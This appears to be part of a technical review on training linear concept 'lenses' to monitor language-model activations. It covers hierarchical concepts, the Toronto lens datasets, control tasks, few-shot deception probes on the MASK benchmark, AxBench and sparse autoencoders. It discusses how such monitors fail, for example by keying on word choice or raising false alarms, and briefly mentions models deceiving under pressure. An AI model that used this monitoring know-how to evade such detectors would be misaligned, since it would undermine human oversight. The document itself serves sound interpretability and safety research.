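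Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, studied names of several tokens and the layers before the last. Their five hierarchies cover locations, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. One chain runs from Babe Ruth to baseball player to athlete. They gave a model a prompt such as "Tokyo is part of" and approximated the model's own computation, from the vector for "Tokyo" at one layer to the vector for "Japan" at a later layer, with a linear map:

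parent vector ≈ W × (child vector) + b

Running the map backwards turns the vector for "Japan" into a direction at the earlier layer. The method assigns a new place to the parent whose direction has the largest dot product with the place's vector. For locations, the training data covered Europe, the Americas and Oceania, and the test data covered Asia and Africa. The data included only facts that the models could already answer correctly.

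On Llama 3.1 8B, this method chose the right parent 75% of the time, compared with 55% for a linear support vector machine, a close relative of the linear lens, and 40% for averages of the children's vectors. Across four Llama and Qwen models, accuracy in individual domains ranged from 53% to 98%. With shuffled parent labels, overall accuracy was below 2% in every model.

This task is easier than a lens's in one respect, because the right parent only has to score higher than the others, while a lens needs a threshold that works for every text. The classifier's errors were also inconsistent with the hierarchy. It identified a dolphin as a cetacean and then as a fish, and it placed Leping, a Chinese city, in India but also in Eastern Asia.

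Sakata and colleagues then tested whether the directions affect what the model writes. For example, they might subtract the France direction from the activations for "Paris", add the Germany direction, and count the edit as a success if the model then gave Germany a higher probability than France. On Llama 3.1 8B, these edits succeeded 56% of the time, compared with 0.14% for random directions of the same size. In Qwen3 14B, however, the directions for organisms identified the right parent concept 80% of the time but changed the answer only 12% of the time. A lens for organisms could therefore work well in that model, even though steering along the same direction, as HatCat proposes, would mostly fail.

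There also seems to be no single direction for "is a kind of" or "is part of". One map shared by all five domains reached 66% accuracy on Llama 3.1 8B but only 36% success in steering. *The quasi-semantic competence of LLMs* (2025) reports a similar pattern in the output matrix of Llama-2-7B-chat, where different classes of part-whole pairs had very different directions. Training a lens for each concept is probably better than looking for general relations and building concepts from them.

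Concepts may also take shape at different depths. Almeida, Zhu and Ning (2026), in *Conceptual Hierarchies within LLMs*, investigated this with activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another and measures the change in the output. In one run, the model was given a sentence saying that a yellow spice from a root is called turmeric. In the other, it was given "The color of a cherry is". They replaced the vector for "cherry" at one layer with the vector for "turmeric" and measured how much the score for "yellow" rose. For each noun, they took a weighted average of the five layers with the largest effects, then averaged over the nouns in each concept.

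The study used 892 prompts covering 241 concepts in three categories (animals, food and trees), and six models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. In most of the 18 combinations of model and category, the narrower concept appeared at an earlier layer than the broader one in 61–78% of pairs. The exceptions were trees in Llama-2-7B (22%) and trees in Gemma-2-9B (89%).

This is weak evidence for choosing an earlier layer for a Dog lens than for an Animal lens. The answers in these prompts are properties such as colour, so the method locates the information the model uses to recall that turmeric is yellow. The model may represent the fact that turmeric is a spice somewhere else.

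### Concepts as combinations of attributes

Park and colleagues define a category by its members, whereas *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) defines it by its attributes. For example, a bird is something that has feathers, lays eggs and can fly, and a bird of prey is a bird that also hunts. Each attribute has a direction and a threshold, which divide the space into two half-spaces. A concept is the region where the half-spaces for its attributes overlap. Adding an attribute shrinks the region, so a narrower concept lies inside a broader one. The concepts form a lattice, a structure in which any two concepts have a nearest shared generalisation and a broadest shared specialisation.

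A linear lens can test for each half-space, but it can't always detect the overlap of two. Suppose a bird of prey must score above zero on both feathers and hunting. Scored on feathers and then hunting, an ostrich is at (3, −1), a wolf at (−1, 3) and an eagle at (1, 1), halfway between them. A linear lens's total at a midpoint is the average of its totals at the two ends, so a lens that rejects the ostrich and the wolf must also reject the eagle. A lens with hidden layers could accept the eagle and still reject the other two. If Xiong's account is right, this is an argument for HatCat's larger lenses.

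Xiong tested it on five parts of WordNet with Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. GPT-4o proposed the attributes and labelled which objects had them. The scores below are F1, which combines precision and recall and is low if either is low.

| | Animals, plants, food | Events, cognition |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting attributes | 78–83% | 70–75% |
| Inferring "is a kind of" | 57–77% | 61–70% |

Random directions scored about 45–50% on attributes. In one case, plants in Mistral-7B, the method scored lower on inferring "is a kind of" (57%) than a simple baseline built from averages (61%). The lower attribute scores for events and cognition suggest that a Deception lens may also score poorly, since deception is at least as abstract. Larger Llama models did better on these domains in particular.

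The lattice adds little to this evidence, because any table of objects and yes-or-no attributes generates one, even if the attributes are random. The proof that the lattice exists therefore does not depend on how models work. Some of the combinations are also doubtful. For the overlap of "horse" and "zebra", the method's top results were "horse", "pony" and "stallion", although no animal is both a horse and a zebra.

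### Parents, siblings and circles

If a child concept's vector contains its parent's, the Animal lens should fire whenever the Bird lens does. We can therefore check a lens pack without labelled text by running both lenses on a large collection and counting the tokens where Bird fires and Animal does not. At each of these tokens, at least one lens is wrong, unless the ontology's link between the two concepts is wrong. Because the vectors share a component, anything that wrongly triggers the Animal lens is likely to raise the Bird lens's score too, so agreement between them is only weak evidence that either is right.

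Siblings are harder to separate because they share so much. In the earlier example, the vectors for Bird (2, 1) and Mammal (2, −1) have a cosine of 0.6. Let these also be the activations for "sparrow" and "dog", and put "invoice" at (0, 0). A Bird lens built by a difference in means depends heavily on its negative examples:

| Negative examples | Direction w | Sparrow | Dog | Invoice | Threshold |
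|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice | (2, 1) | 5 | 3 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Dog | (0, 2) | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | (1, 1.5) | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.9 |

The threshold here is halfway between the average scores of the positive and negative examples. With only invoices as negatives, the lens fires on dogs because it has mostly learned Animal. With only dogs as negatives, it can't determine whether an invoice is a bird. With both, it classifies birds, dogs and invoices correctly. Unrelated concepts should generally cause less trouble because training tends to place them at nearly right angles in the output matrix, according to a theoretical argument in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024).

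Some concepts do not fit on a single line, as *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels et al., 2025) argues. Months, for example, lie in a circle that follows the seasons. If the twelve months are equally spaced, June and August score 87% as high as July along July's direction, so a July lens has only a narrow gap for its threshold. A lens for Month in general can't use the circle, because any direction in its plane that raises January's score lowers July's by the same amount. It would need some other component that all the months share.

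### Concepts missing from the list

No ontology is complete, and a missing concept can make the listed ones appear to contradict each other. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who thinks the Earth is flat and describes every place by its distance from the North Pole and from the South Pole. On the surface, getting closer to one pole means getting farther from the other. But diving into the ocean brings the traveller closer to both, which makes no sense without a concept of depth.

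Their definition takes two listed concepts and one unlisted feature. The unlisted features come from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained without labels to split activations into many features. Each of the three pairs gets a plus if its members tend to rise together and a minus if one tends to fall as the other rises. The triple is frustrated if the product of the three signs is negative. With two poles and depth, all three signs are minus, so the triple is frustrated. The researchers weight each comparison by how much the directions matter to a particular prediction, but ordinary angles did not reveal the problem in their tests.

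On 600 synthetic datasets, frustration lowered the accuracy of classifiers that had to predict through the listed concepts. An unrestricted classifier did about equally well whether the hidden concept contradicted the listed ones or reinforced them, so frustration had not made the task itself harder.

Parisini and colleagues then trained classifiers to detect sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines. The concept list included positive and negative sentiment, which oppose each other, but not sentiment intensity, which rises with both. Adding intensity reduced the frustration between the original two. A test on photographs of gulls and terns gave the same result. Both effects were barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

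These classifiers learn all their concepts together. HatCat trains each lens separately, so a concept missing from its list would not distort the weights of the other lenses in the same way, but it could still mislead someone reading the scores. Suppose a list includes Honesty and Deception but no concept for discussing truthfulness in general. Both scores might rise in a passage about a perjury trial, as if the model were being honest and deceptive at once. A sparse autoencoder could help find such gaps, because a feature that rises with two supposedly opposite lenses is a good candidate for a new entry in the ontology.

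## Training a lens and testing it on held-out text

Most of the evidence so far comes from isolated words and short prompts, but a lens has to work on sentences. Abdelwahab and colleagues at the University of Toronto built lenses for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy, carrying out every step from writing a definition to testing the lenses on thousands of held-out examples. Their four datasets contain 45,770 examples, and anyone can reuse them to train lenses for another model.

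### From a definition to labelled pairs

The researchers first drafted a definition of each concept. They had a language model write examples without showing it the draft, labelled the examples themselves, and looked for features they had relied on in labelling but left out of the draft. After two or three rounds, they had defined ambition as wanting to reach a goal, a better position or some other result by one's own "efforts, skill, or courage". By that definition, a man who merely hopes to inherit a fortune is not ambitious.

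Next they needed positive and negative texts that differed only in the concept. They took 30,000 passages of one to three sentences from Project Gutenberg, a free library of e-books, as templates. GPT-4o then wrote two texts from the same template, one with the concept and one without it, keeping the order of subjects and verbs but changing the meaning. In one template, a woman spends a day, a night and the next day baking brown bread. In the positive version, a woman works day and night to develop innovative apps. In the negative version, she spends an evening and the following morning sorting family albums. They also set a context in the prompts, such as sports or politics, and changed it every five examples to vary the subject matter.

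These prompts made the task fairly easy because they required the concept to be obvious in the positive texts and ruled out even its opposite in the negative ones. The datasets therefore probably contain few near misses, such as a text about someone who has given up on a goal. A lens is most likely to make mistakes on these texts.

GPT-4o does not always follow instructions, so the researchers used it again, with a different prompt, to label every text by the definition. They checked this labelling prompt against human labels:

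| Concept | Texts in dataset | Texts with human labels | Agreement with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambition | 11,854 | 360 | 98% |
| Investigation | 8,296 | 500 | 92% |
| Democracy | 10,270 | 600 | 92% |
| Envy | 15,350 | 471 | 93% |

Four people labelled the texts for ambition and envy. The researchers left out 66 texts on which the four were too divided or unsure, so the figures for those two concepts cover only the clearer cases. One person labelled all the texts for investigation and democracy.

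Finally, they kept only the pairs in which GPT-4o had labelled one text "present" and the other "absent". This removed many labelling mistakes, because one wrong label usually gives both texts in a pair the same label. They also removed pairs containing any form of the concept's name or its closest synonyms, such as "ambitious" or "aspire", so that a lens could not pass the test just by detecting one of these words.

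### Accuracy on held-out text

For the concept "ambition", the 70/10/20 split gives about 8,300 texts for training, 1,190 for validation and 2,370 for testing. An accuracy of 91% on that many test texts has a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points, whereas the margin would be about 9 points with HatCat's 40 test examples.

The researchers ran the texts through seven open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. At each layer they trained five lenses from different random starts and averaged the results. In Llama-3-8B, lenses that read the last token had these accuracies:

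| | Layer 1 | Layer 15 | Layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambition | 81% | 91% | 92% |
| Investigation | 83% | 90% | 92% |
| Democracy | 79% | 96% | 95% |
| Envy | 84% | 95% | 94% |

Nearly all of the improvement comes in the first half of the network. Model size matters surprisingly little. The lenses at layer 15 of Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has about one-sixteenth as many parameters, still reached 89–95%. This is encouraging for abstract concepts, which did worse than animals and plants in Xiong's tests.

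The scores measure agreement with GPT-4o, not with people. The democracy lens agreed with GPT-4o's labels 96% of the time, whereas GPT-4o agreed with the human labeller only 92% of the time. Filtering the pairs probably made the final labels more accurate than the 92% figure suggests, but a lens that reproduced GPT-4o's remaining mistakes would still be scored as correct on them.

A lens with 91% accuracy would also raise many false alarms in use. If its false-positive rate were 9% and only one text in a hundred contained ambition, about nine in ten alarms would be false.

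### Choosing a layer and a position

Anyone who trains a lens has to choose which layer it reads and whether it reads the last token or the average of all tokens (mean pooling). The final layer is a common default, but usually not the best choice. *Reading Between the Layers* (Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) compared the layers of 25 models on 13 datasets. Across its 383 main comparisons, the final layer was best only 24% of the time, and the best layer beat it by 3 points on average.

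The best layer also depended on the position. With mean pooling, it came early in the network in 61% of runs, whereas with a special summary token it came late in 67%. This makes sense because averaging combines information from every token directly, while a single token contains information from the others only after attention has moved it there. The Toronto results fit this pattern, since the average beat the last token at most layers and the gap narrowed in the deeper ones. But most of Batra and colleagues' models were small encoders, which process text in both directions, so their exact percentages may not apply to models like Llama.

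In larger models, the best layer varies with the concept. Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, trained probes to detect what a user's request calls for. In Llama 3.1 8B, the best layer was 7 for detecting whether the request needs calculation or reasoning, 14 for whether it needs outside information, and 16 for whether it changes something in the world, such as a booking. A lens pack that read the same layer for every concept would probably lose some accuracy. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the best layer for truthfulness probes was the same in the pretrained and chat versions of every model family tested. Someone adapting a lens pack to a model's chat version may be able to keep the same layers, even if the lenses need retraining.

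The choice of layer should depend on validation data, because picking the best of 32 test scores makes a lens look better than it is. If all 32 layers had a true accuracy of 91% and their test scores varied independently, the best score would be too high by about two standard errors on average, which is 1.2 percentage points with 2,370 test texts and 9 points with 40. The real effect is smaller because neighbouring layers have similar activations and tend to make the same mistakes.

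No choice of token position is clearly best. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) compared several for environmental, social and governance topics. The last token worked best for the environmental topic, while max pooling, which takes the highest value of each entry in the activation vector across all tokens, worked best for the other two.

Whatever the token position, a lens should be used the way it was trained. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fitted directions to the last token, then scored every token with them and took the maximum. This lowered the AUROC, so monitors that run a last-token lens on every token may also detect concepts less well. Averaging dilutes short passages in long texts, where a 15-token sentence makes up only 5% of a 300-token average. When Abdelwahab and colleagues tried their lenses on longer stories, the averaged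 readings no longer followed the concept.

### How much word choice explains

A last-token lens can do no better than chance at layer 0, before any transformer layer has run. But when Abdelwahab and colleagues averaged the input vectors of all the tokens, their ambition lens reached 87%.

The algebra shows what such a lens has to work with. If e₁, e₂, … e_T are the input vectors of a text with T tokens, then

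w·(e₁ + e₂ + … + e_T)/T + b = (w·e₁ + w·e₂ + … + w·e_T)/T + b

Each token in the vocabulary has a fixed score, w·e, and the lens averages the scores of the tokens in the text, so context and word order don't affect the result. "Lena wants to win, not to play" and "Lena wants to play, not to win" get the same score, although only the first is about ambition.

The lens does well anyway because GPT-4o used different words in the two kinds of text. In the published examples for ambition, the positive texts include "milestone", "excel", "startup" and "pioneering", while the negative texts include "albums", "reminisce", "gallery" and "elderly".

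Banning the concept's name does little to remove such cues. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) tested this with older word vectors, which give each word the same vector in every context. A language model wrote stories about twelve emotions, with instructions never to use the emotion's name or a direct synonym. Averages of the word vectors still separated each emotion from the other eleven with an AUROC of 0.84–0.88. Using only the vector for the emotion's name, with no stories to train on, gave 0.75–0.80. In a set of human-written comments, removing every comment with an emotion word or synonym lowered the AUROC by only about 0.01.

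Words are reasonable evidence of ambition, and a person who saw "startup" and "milestone" would also suspect it. But a classifier that only averages word scores doesn't use a language model's layers, so its 87% accuracy is a fairer baseline for the ambition lens than 50%. The last-token lens at layer 15 has an error rate of 9%, compared with 13% for that baseline.

Last-token lenses may also depend heavily on word choice. Attention adds up weighted averages of vectors computed from earlier tokens, so a single layer can give the final full stop something close to an average of the words before it. This could account for most of the 79–84% at layer 1. *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features* (Kunz and Kuhlmann, 2020) measured how much of the surrounding text a single vector contains in BERT, an encoder that Google released in 2018. From one token's vector at layer 3,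 a small classifier could identify the next word 62% of the time, compared with about 12% at layer 0. A probe with that much information about nearby words may not need anything the model has worked out from them.

The best way to check whether a lens detects more than the wording is to test it on texts whose wording points to the wrong answer. Choo and colleagues made 220 requests of this kind. In one, a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables, and the question is how many cables the report lists. The title makes it seem necessary to look up live inventory, but the request already contains the answer. On these requests, the probes for four models were 20 to 24 points more accurate than the best classifier that used only the text. So the activations contained something more useful than the words alone.

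Barenholtz's results on pain are similar. Averaged word vectors separated sentences about pain from other sentences with an AUROC of 0.85–0.88, not far below the 0.91–1.00 that other researchers had reported for 25 language models. When the other sentences were about intense positive experiences, the word vectors scored only 0.66–0.71, while directions from the language models separated the two groups in every model. Activations seem to have the greatest advantage over word vectors on near misses. The Toronto datasets probably contain few of these, so the four-point gain may understate what the lenses can do.

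### What control tasks can rule out

A probe can also get a high score by learning the task itself, with little help from the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the vectors of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they randomly gave each word one of the 45 part-of-speech labels and kept it fixed, so "dog" might be labelled an adverb in every sentence. A probe can only do well on this task by recognising each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

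| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The largest probe was only 0.1 points better than the linear one on the real task but much better at memorising, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang concluded that probes with hundreds of hidden units are needlessly large. This favours linear lenses over HatCat's, which have hidden layers of 128 and 64 units. However, a linear probe was less accurate than a network on Hewitt and Liang's harder task of finding the word that each word depends on grammatically.

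As a different kind of control, Abdelwahab and colleagues scrambled the labels of the training and validation texts, trained new lenses and scored them on the original test set. In a separate run, they kept the labels but randomised the input tokens. Accuracy fell to about 50% in both runs, at every layer of every model. They took this as evidence that the lenses had not simply learned the concepts by themselves.

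The lenses trained on scrambled labels were almost bound to average about 50%, though. Suppose one random set of labels produces a lens with weights w and bias b that scores 60% on the test. Flipping every label produces a lens with weights −w and bias −b, which gives the opposite answer on every text and scores 40%. Both sets of labels are equally likely, so the average is 50%. This is true at any layer, and also for the lens that only averages word scores. In Hewitt and Liang's control task, a word keeps its random label in the test, so a probe that memorises labels does well. The Toronto labels were random for each text, so memorising them couldn't help on new texts. The scrambled runs can reveal errors such as an unbalanced test set or a fault in the scoring code, but they can't show whether a lens relies on word choice.

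Kunz and Kuhlmann argue more broadly that random labels, random inputs and small probes all fail to rule out that a probe uses only the identity of nearby words. If they are right, Barez and colleagues go too far in calling high selectivity a sign that the model "genuinely encodes" a property.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that selectivity depends on the vectors as well as the probe. In Hewitt and Liang's results, the same kind of linear probe scored 71.2% on random labels at ELMo's first layer and 65.2% at the second, although its accuracy on the real task was nearly the same at both. Words are probably easier to identify from the first layer, which makes their labels easier to memorise.

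More useful controls target a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on vectors from a model's written-out reasoning. A probe could score well by detecting only a vector's position in the reasoning, so one control gave every vector at the same position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels among vectors at the same position. The real probes beat the second control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.26–0.28 AUROC, so they were detecting more than position. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) recommends two controls for probes that separate two sets of texts: random labels, and the strongest classifier that uses only surface differences between the sets. For the ambition lens, the 87% result from averaged input vectors is a good start on the second control.

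Abdelwahab and colleagues also limited the size of their lenses. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, and let each lens use only the top 20, 40 or 80. For ambition in Llama-3-8B, the accuracies were:

| | 20 weights | 40 weights | 80 weights | 4,096 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 70% | 75% | 82% | 81% |
| Layer 15 | 74% | 78% | 80% | 91% |
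| Layer 32 | 73% | 84% | 88% | 92% |

The researchers think that small lenses keep good accuracy, which suggests that the information is in the activations and not in the lens. This is reasonable for layer 32, but at layer 15, reducing the lens to 80 weights more than doubles its error rate, from 9% to 20%. The directions came from the Gutenberg templates, and some of the information about ambition evidently lies in directions in which those passages vary little.

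At layer 1, a small lens can do better than a large one. The lens for democracy was 88% accurate with 80 weights and 79% accurate with all 4,096. Any lens with 80 weights is equivalent to some lens with 4,096, so the larger lens could have matched the smaller one, but it most likely overfitted its roughly 7,200 training texts.

### One generator for training and test texts

The main limitation the researchers acknowledge is that GPT-4o wrote all the texts with the same prompts, so the training and test texts share its writing habits. They say the test accuracy may be "slightly misleading". It could be more than slightly misleading, because the result with averaged input vectors shows that GPT-4o's vocabulary alone is enough for 87% accuracy.

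The researchers also checked only a sample of the texts against the templates, so other patterns may reveal the labels. The human labellers were students, not expert linguists, and some of the texts were quite subjective. Four concepts are too few to predict how well a pack of thousands would work.

A second test set written by another language model, or by people, would be an easy improvement. If the ambition lens still scored about 90% on it while the word-average lens dropped to 70%, that would be much stronger evidence than the current four-point gap. If both dropped to 70%, the likely explanation would be that both lenses had relied on GPT-4o's writing habits.

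### Training with few positive examples

The Toronto lenses had thousands of positive examples, but researchers may have only a handful of confirmed cases of a model deceiving someone, and huge amounts of ordinary text. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested whether the extra negative examples help. They trained probes on Gemma-2-9B's activations to detect spam in the Enron email collection, and on Llama-3.3-70B's activations to detect dishonest answers in the MASK benchmark. MASK first establishes a model's answer to a neutral question, then pressures the model to answer differently.

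For each number of positives, they compared training on an equal number of negatives with training on all the negatives they had (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty). The table shows how much the larger set of negatives improved the results, averaged over the five probes with the highest AUROC. Recall is measured at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| | 1–10 positives | 50–150 positives |
|---|---|---|
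| Spam, AUROC | +0.045 | 0.000 |
| Spam, recall | +0.093 | +0.015 |
| Honesty, AUROC | +0.055 | +0.007 |
| Honesty, recall | +0.034 | +0.041 |

A difference in means gives a rough idea of why this works. The random error in each average shrinks with the number of examples, so the squared error of the difference is proportional to

1/(number of positives) + 1/(number of negatives)

With three positives and three negatives, the sum is 1/3 + 1/3, or about 0.67. With three positives and 1,750 negatives, it is about 0.33, the same as with six of each. By this measure, if the two groups start out equal in size, adding negatives helps no more than doubling both groups. Extra negatives can also help a trained probe learn how ordinary text varies.

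With so few positives, the loss needs weighting. A probe that never fired would be right on 99.8% of a training set with three positives and 1,750 negatives. Tyagi and Heimersheim gave the two classes equal total weight when training their linear probes, so here each positive would count as much as about 583 negatives.

They also had GPT-4o-mini write extra spam emails based on one to ten real ones. For the five best probes, doubling the positives with these emails worked best, raising AUROC by 0.026 and recall by 0.104. This was about as good as doubling the real examples. At ten or twenty times the original number, performance got worse, probably because the probes started to learn GPT-4o-mini's style. Probes on larger models generally needed fewer positives, though the trend across the Qwen3 family was not entirely consistent.

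These results are promising but narrow. Spam is an easy concept for a modern language model, and Tyagi and Heimersheim tried only one layer per model. The benefit of extra negatives did not clearly carry over from emails to text messages. The reported averages also cover only the five probes that performed best, which someone with just three examples of deception could not reliably identify. Some of the synthetic emails were nearly identical, and this problem could be worse for deception. If only the deceptive model itself could write new examples of its deception, people could not easily check whether those examples were accurate or varied enough to train on.

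## Linear lenses compared with other concept detectors

The 91% accuracy of the Toronto ambition lens is hard to judge without scores for other detectors on the same texts. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve detectors on 500 concepts in two sizes of Gemma 2, the predecessor of the model that HatCat used. Simple linear methods scored about as high as a separate language model that judged the text, and much higher than features from sparse autoencoders. But the directions from most of these linear methods worked badly for steering.

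### How AxBench makes its texts

AxBench takes its concepts from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes names for sparse-autoencoder features. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini writes 72 positive examples by answering instructions and working the concept into every answer. All the concepts share the same 72 negative examples, which are Gemma's ordinary answers to other instructions.

The test set has about 72 texts per concept, including hard negatives. To make these, GPT-4o-mini picks a word related to the concept that also has an unrelated meaning, then writes a text that uses the unrelated meaning. For a concept about rivers, the text might be about a bank that lends money.

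Each text costs less than $0.00006, so the training texts for one concept cost under a cent. At that price, 144 texts for each of HatCat's 7,947 concepts would cost less than $70.

GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples and Gemma wrote the ordinary negatives, so a detector can score well partly by picking up differences in style between the two models. The hard negatives reduce this problem because GPT-4o-mini wrote them too. About 30% of the ordinary negatives answer instructions about code or mathematics, which makes them easy to separate from prose.

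### Detection and steering scores

The table shows averages over two layers of each model. In the prompting row, the detector is a separate language model that rates each text 0, 1 or 2 for the concept. Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which trains a single direction for detection and steering together.

| | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
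| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its name | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The differences between the top three detectors are not statistically significant, so the method used to find the direction seems to matter little. Prompting may be slightly better than its score suggests, because with only three ratings, many positive texts get the same rating as negative ones, and AUROC counts each such tie as half a success.

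The linear methods' lead over word counts is small here, but it grows when the concept is rare. Wu and colleagues added 3,600 negatives per concept, which left about 1% of the texts positive. At one layer of Gemma 2 2B, F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.71 for difference in means, from 0.88 to 0.53 for word counts and from 0.85 to 0.44 for prompting. The lead of difference in means over word counts therefore grew from 4 points to 18. Prompting's score probably fell so far because three ratings allow only two useful thresholds, too few to trade recall for fewer false alarms.

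These results may not carry over to concepts like Deception. Wu and colleagues say Neuronpedia's names often refer to particular words and miss "high-level abstractions". GPT-4o-mini also put each concept into the text on purpose, whereas the writer of a deceptive text usually hides the deception.

The steering score combines three ratings of the output, for the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The linear probe detects concepts almost as well as anything in the table but steers worse than everything else in it. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose that the activations are two numbers,

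(s + n, n)

where s is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent, and n is unrelated variation that averages zero. The weights (1, −1) give (s + n) − n = s, which is a perfect detector. But the concept itself only changes the first number, so adding (1, −1) to the activations disturbs the second number as well. The difference in means is (1, 0), exactly the change that the concept makes. It is a noisier detector, because n stays in its score, but a better direction for steering.

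A single direction may also not be enough to steer toward a broad category. *MAxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) tested ten methods on six such categories, including animals, countries and days of the week. Affine subspaces, which are flat regions with several dimensions and an offset from zero, steered more reliably than single directions. Most of the advantage came from the offset, and no method consistently did better than prompting.

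### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder turns each activation vector into thousands of feature values, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the vector from them. Its training rewards accurate rebuilding with few active features. In the autoencoders that Wu and colleagues tested, the value of one feature is

h·w + b if that total is above a threshold, and 0 otherwise

An autoencoder feature has nearly the same form as a linear lens, so *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) treats an autoencoder as a set of linear probes whose labels are not yet known. A person or, usually, another language model has to name each feature from the texts that activate it.

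Naming the features seems to be the weakest step. When Wu and colleagues ignored the names and used the labelled training texts to pick the best feature for each concept, AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, closing about 90% of the gap to difference in means. But this selection method needs the same labelled texts as a linear lens, and the lens still did slightly better.

Several replies to AxBench found that autoencoders steer much better with carefully chosen features:

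- *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) selected features by their effect on the model's output. They came first among the activation-based methods at one layer of Gemma 2 9B, and reached 90.7% of the best method's score at another.
- *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) also found that selecting features improved steering, in all three models it tested.
- *From Input to Output* (2026) combined evidence about the texts that activate a feature with evidence about the feature's effect on the output. This was 23.2% better than no selection, on a measure that combines steering scores with the share of features kept.
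- Jørgensen and Hansen matched features to the tags that users had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". The features then steered almost as well as LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning, though still not as well as prompting.

These are real improvements, but they concern steering. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough test of detection in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using 113 datasets. The tasks ranged from spotting front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows logically from another. For each dataset, they trained a classifier on the 16 or 128 sparse autoencoder features that differed most between positive and negative examples. They then tested whether adding this classifier to five ordinary methods, including logistic regression and small neural networks, improved results when the method was chosen by its performance on validation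 data.

The autoencoder classifier scored best in validation on 14 of the 113 datasets, but adding it slightly lowered the average test score. The researchers had expected it to help with difficult data, so they tested it with as few as two training examples and with very unequal class sizes. They also compared an autoencoder classifier directly with logistic regression when up to half the labels were wrong. It brought no meaningful improvement in any of these conditions.

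*SynthSAEBench* (2026) avoided the naming problem by using artificial activations with known features. Linear probes reached an F1 of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best autoencoder. The probes had well over a million labelled training vectors, so the gap may be different for a lens trained on 100 texts.

One cause of such gaps is feature absorption. *Feature Hedging* (2025) measures it by looking for cases where a linear probe gives the right answer but the concept's main features stay at zero and some other feature fires instead. For example, a feature for animals might fire on most animals but not on "spaniel", because a feature for dogs already accounts for that part of the vector. Training a linear Animal lens does not encourage this omission, because it penalises every missed animal.

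### Recursive feature machines

A recursive feature machine fits a nonlinear predictor f to labelled activations and then finds the directions to which f is most sensitive. The gradient of f at an example lists how much the prediction would change if each number in h rose slightly. The method multiplies each gradient by its own transpose, which gives a matrix, and averages over the n training examples:

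M = (1/n) × Σ ∇f(hᵢ) ∇f(hᵢ)ᵀ

It uses M to give more weight to the sensitive directions, refits f, and repeats. The concept vector is M's top eigenvector, the direction in which the predictions change most.

Suppose two examples have gradients (3, 1) and (3, −1). The average matrix has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the top eigenvector is (1, 0). The second number affects the two predictions in opposite ways, and the first dominates. If f were linear, its gradient would be w at every example, and the method would return the direction of an ordinary linear lens.

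In a paper published in *Science* in February 2026, Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan, Boix-Adserà and Belkin fit such a predictor at every layer and combine the layers' outputs into one score. According to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*, they identified and steered 512 concepts in five classes, including fears, moods and locations. Finding the patterns for a concept took fewer than 500 training examples and less than a minute on one A100 graphics card. At a minute each, finding the patterns for all 7,947 of HatCat's concepts would take about five and a half days.

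*Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) used steering directions to monitor concepts on 11 tasks. Directions from recursive feature machines were reliable, but those from ReFT, the fine-tuning method behind ReFT-r1, were not. ReFT-r1 itself did well on AxBench, probably because it is trained partly to detect concepts.

### Sustainability text

Linear probes did better than recursive feature machines in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, although the researchers, at Leiden University, had expected recursive feature machines to be the strongest method. The study used sentences from company reports and news articles, 2,000 for each of three topics, and three experts labelled every sentence. People wrote these texts, which makes them a useful complement to AxBench. The table shows each method's best accuracy across the models tested.

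| | Environmental | Social | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned classifier | 95.7% | 93.4% | 89.7% |
| Linear probe | 95.1% | 92.2% | 86.4% |
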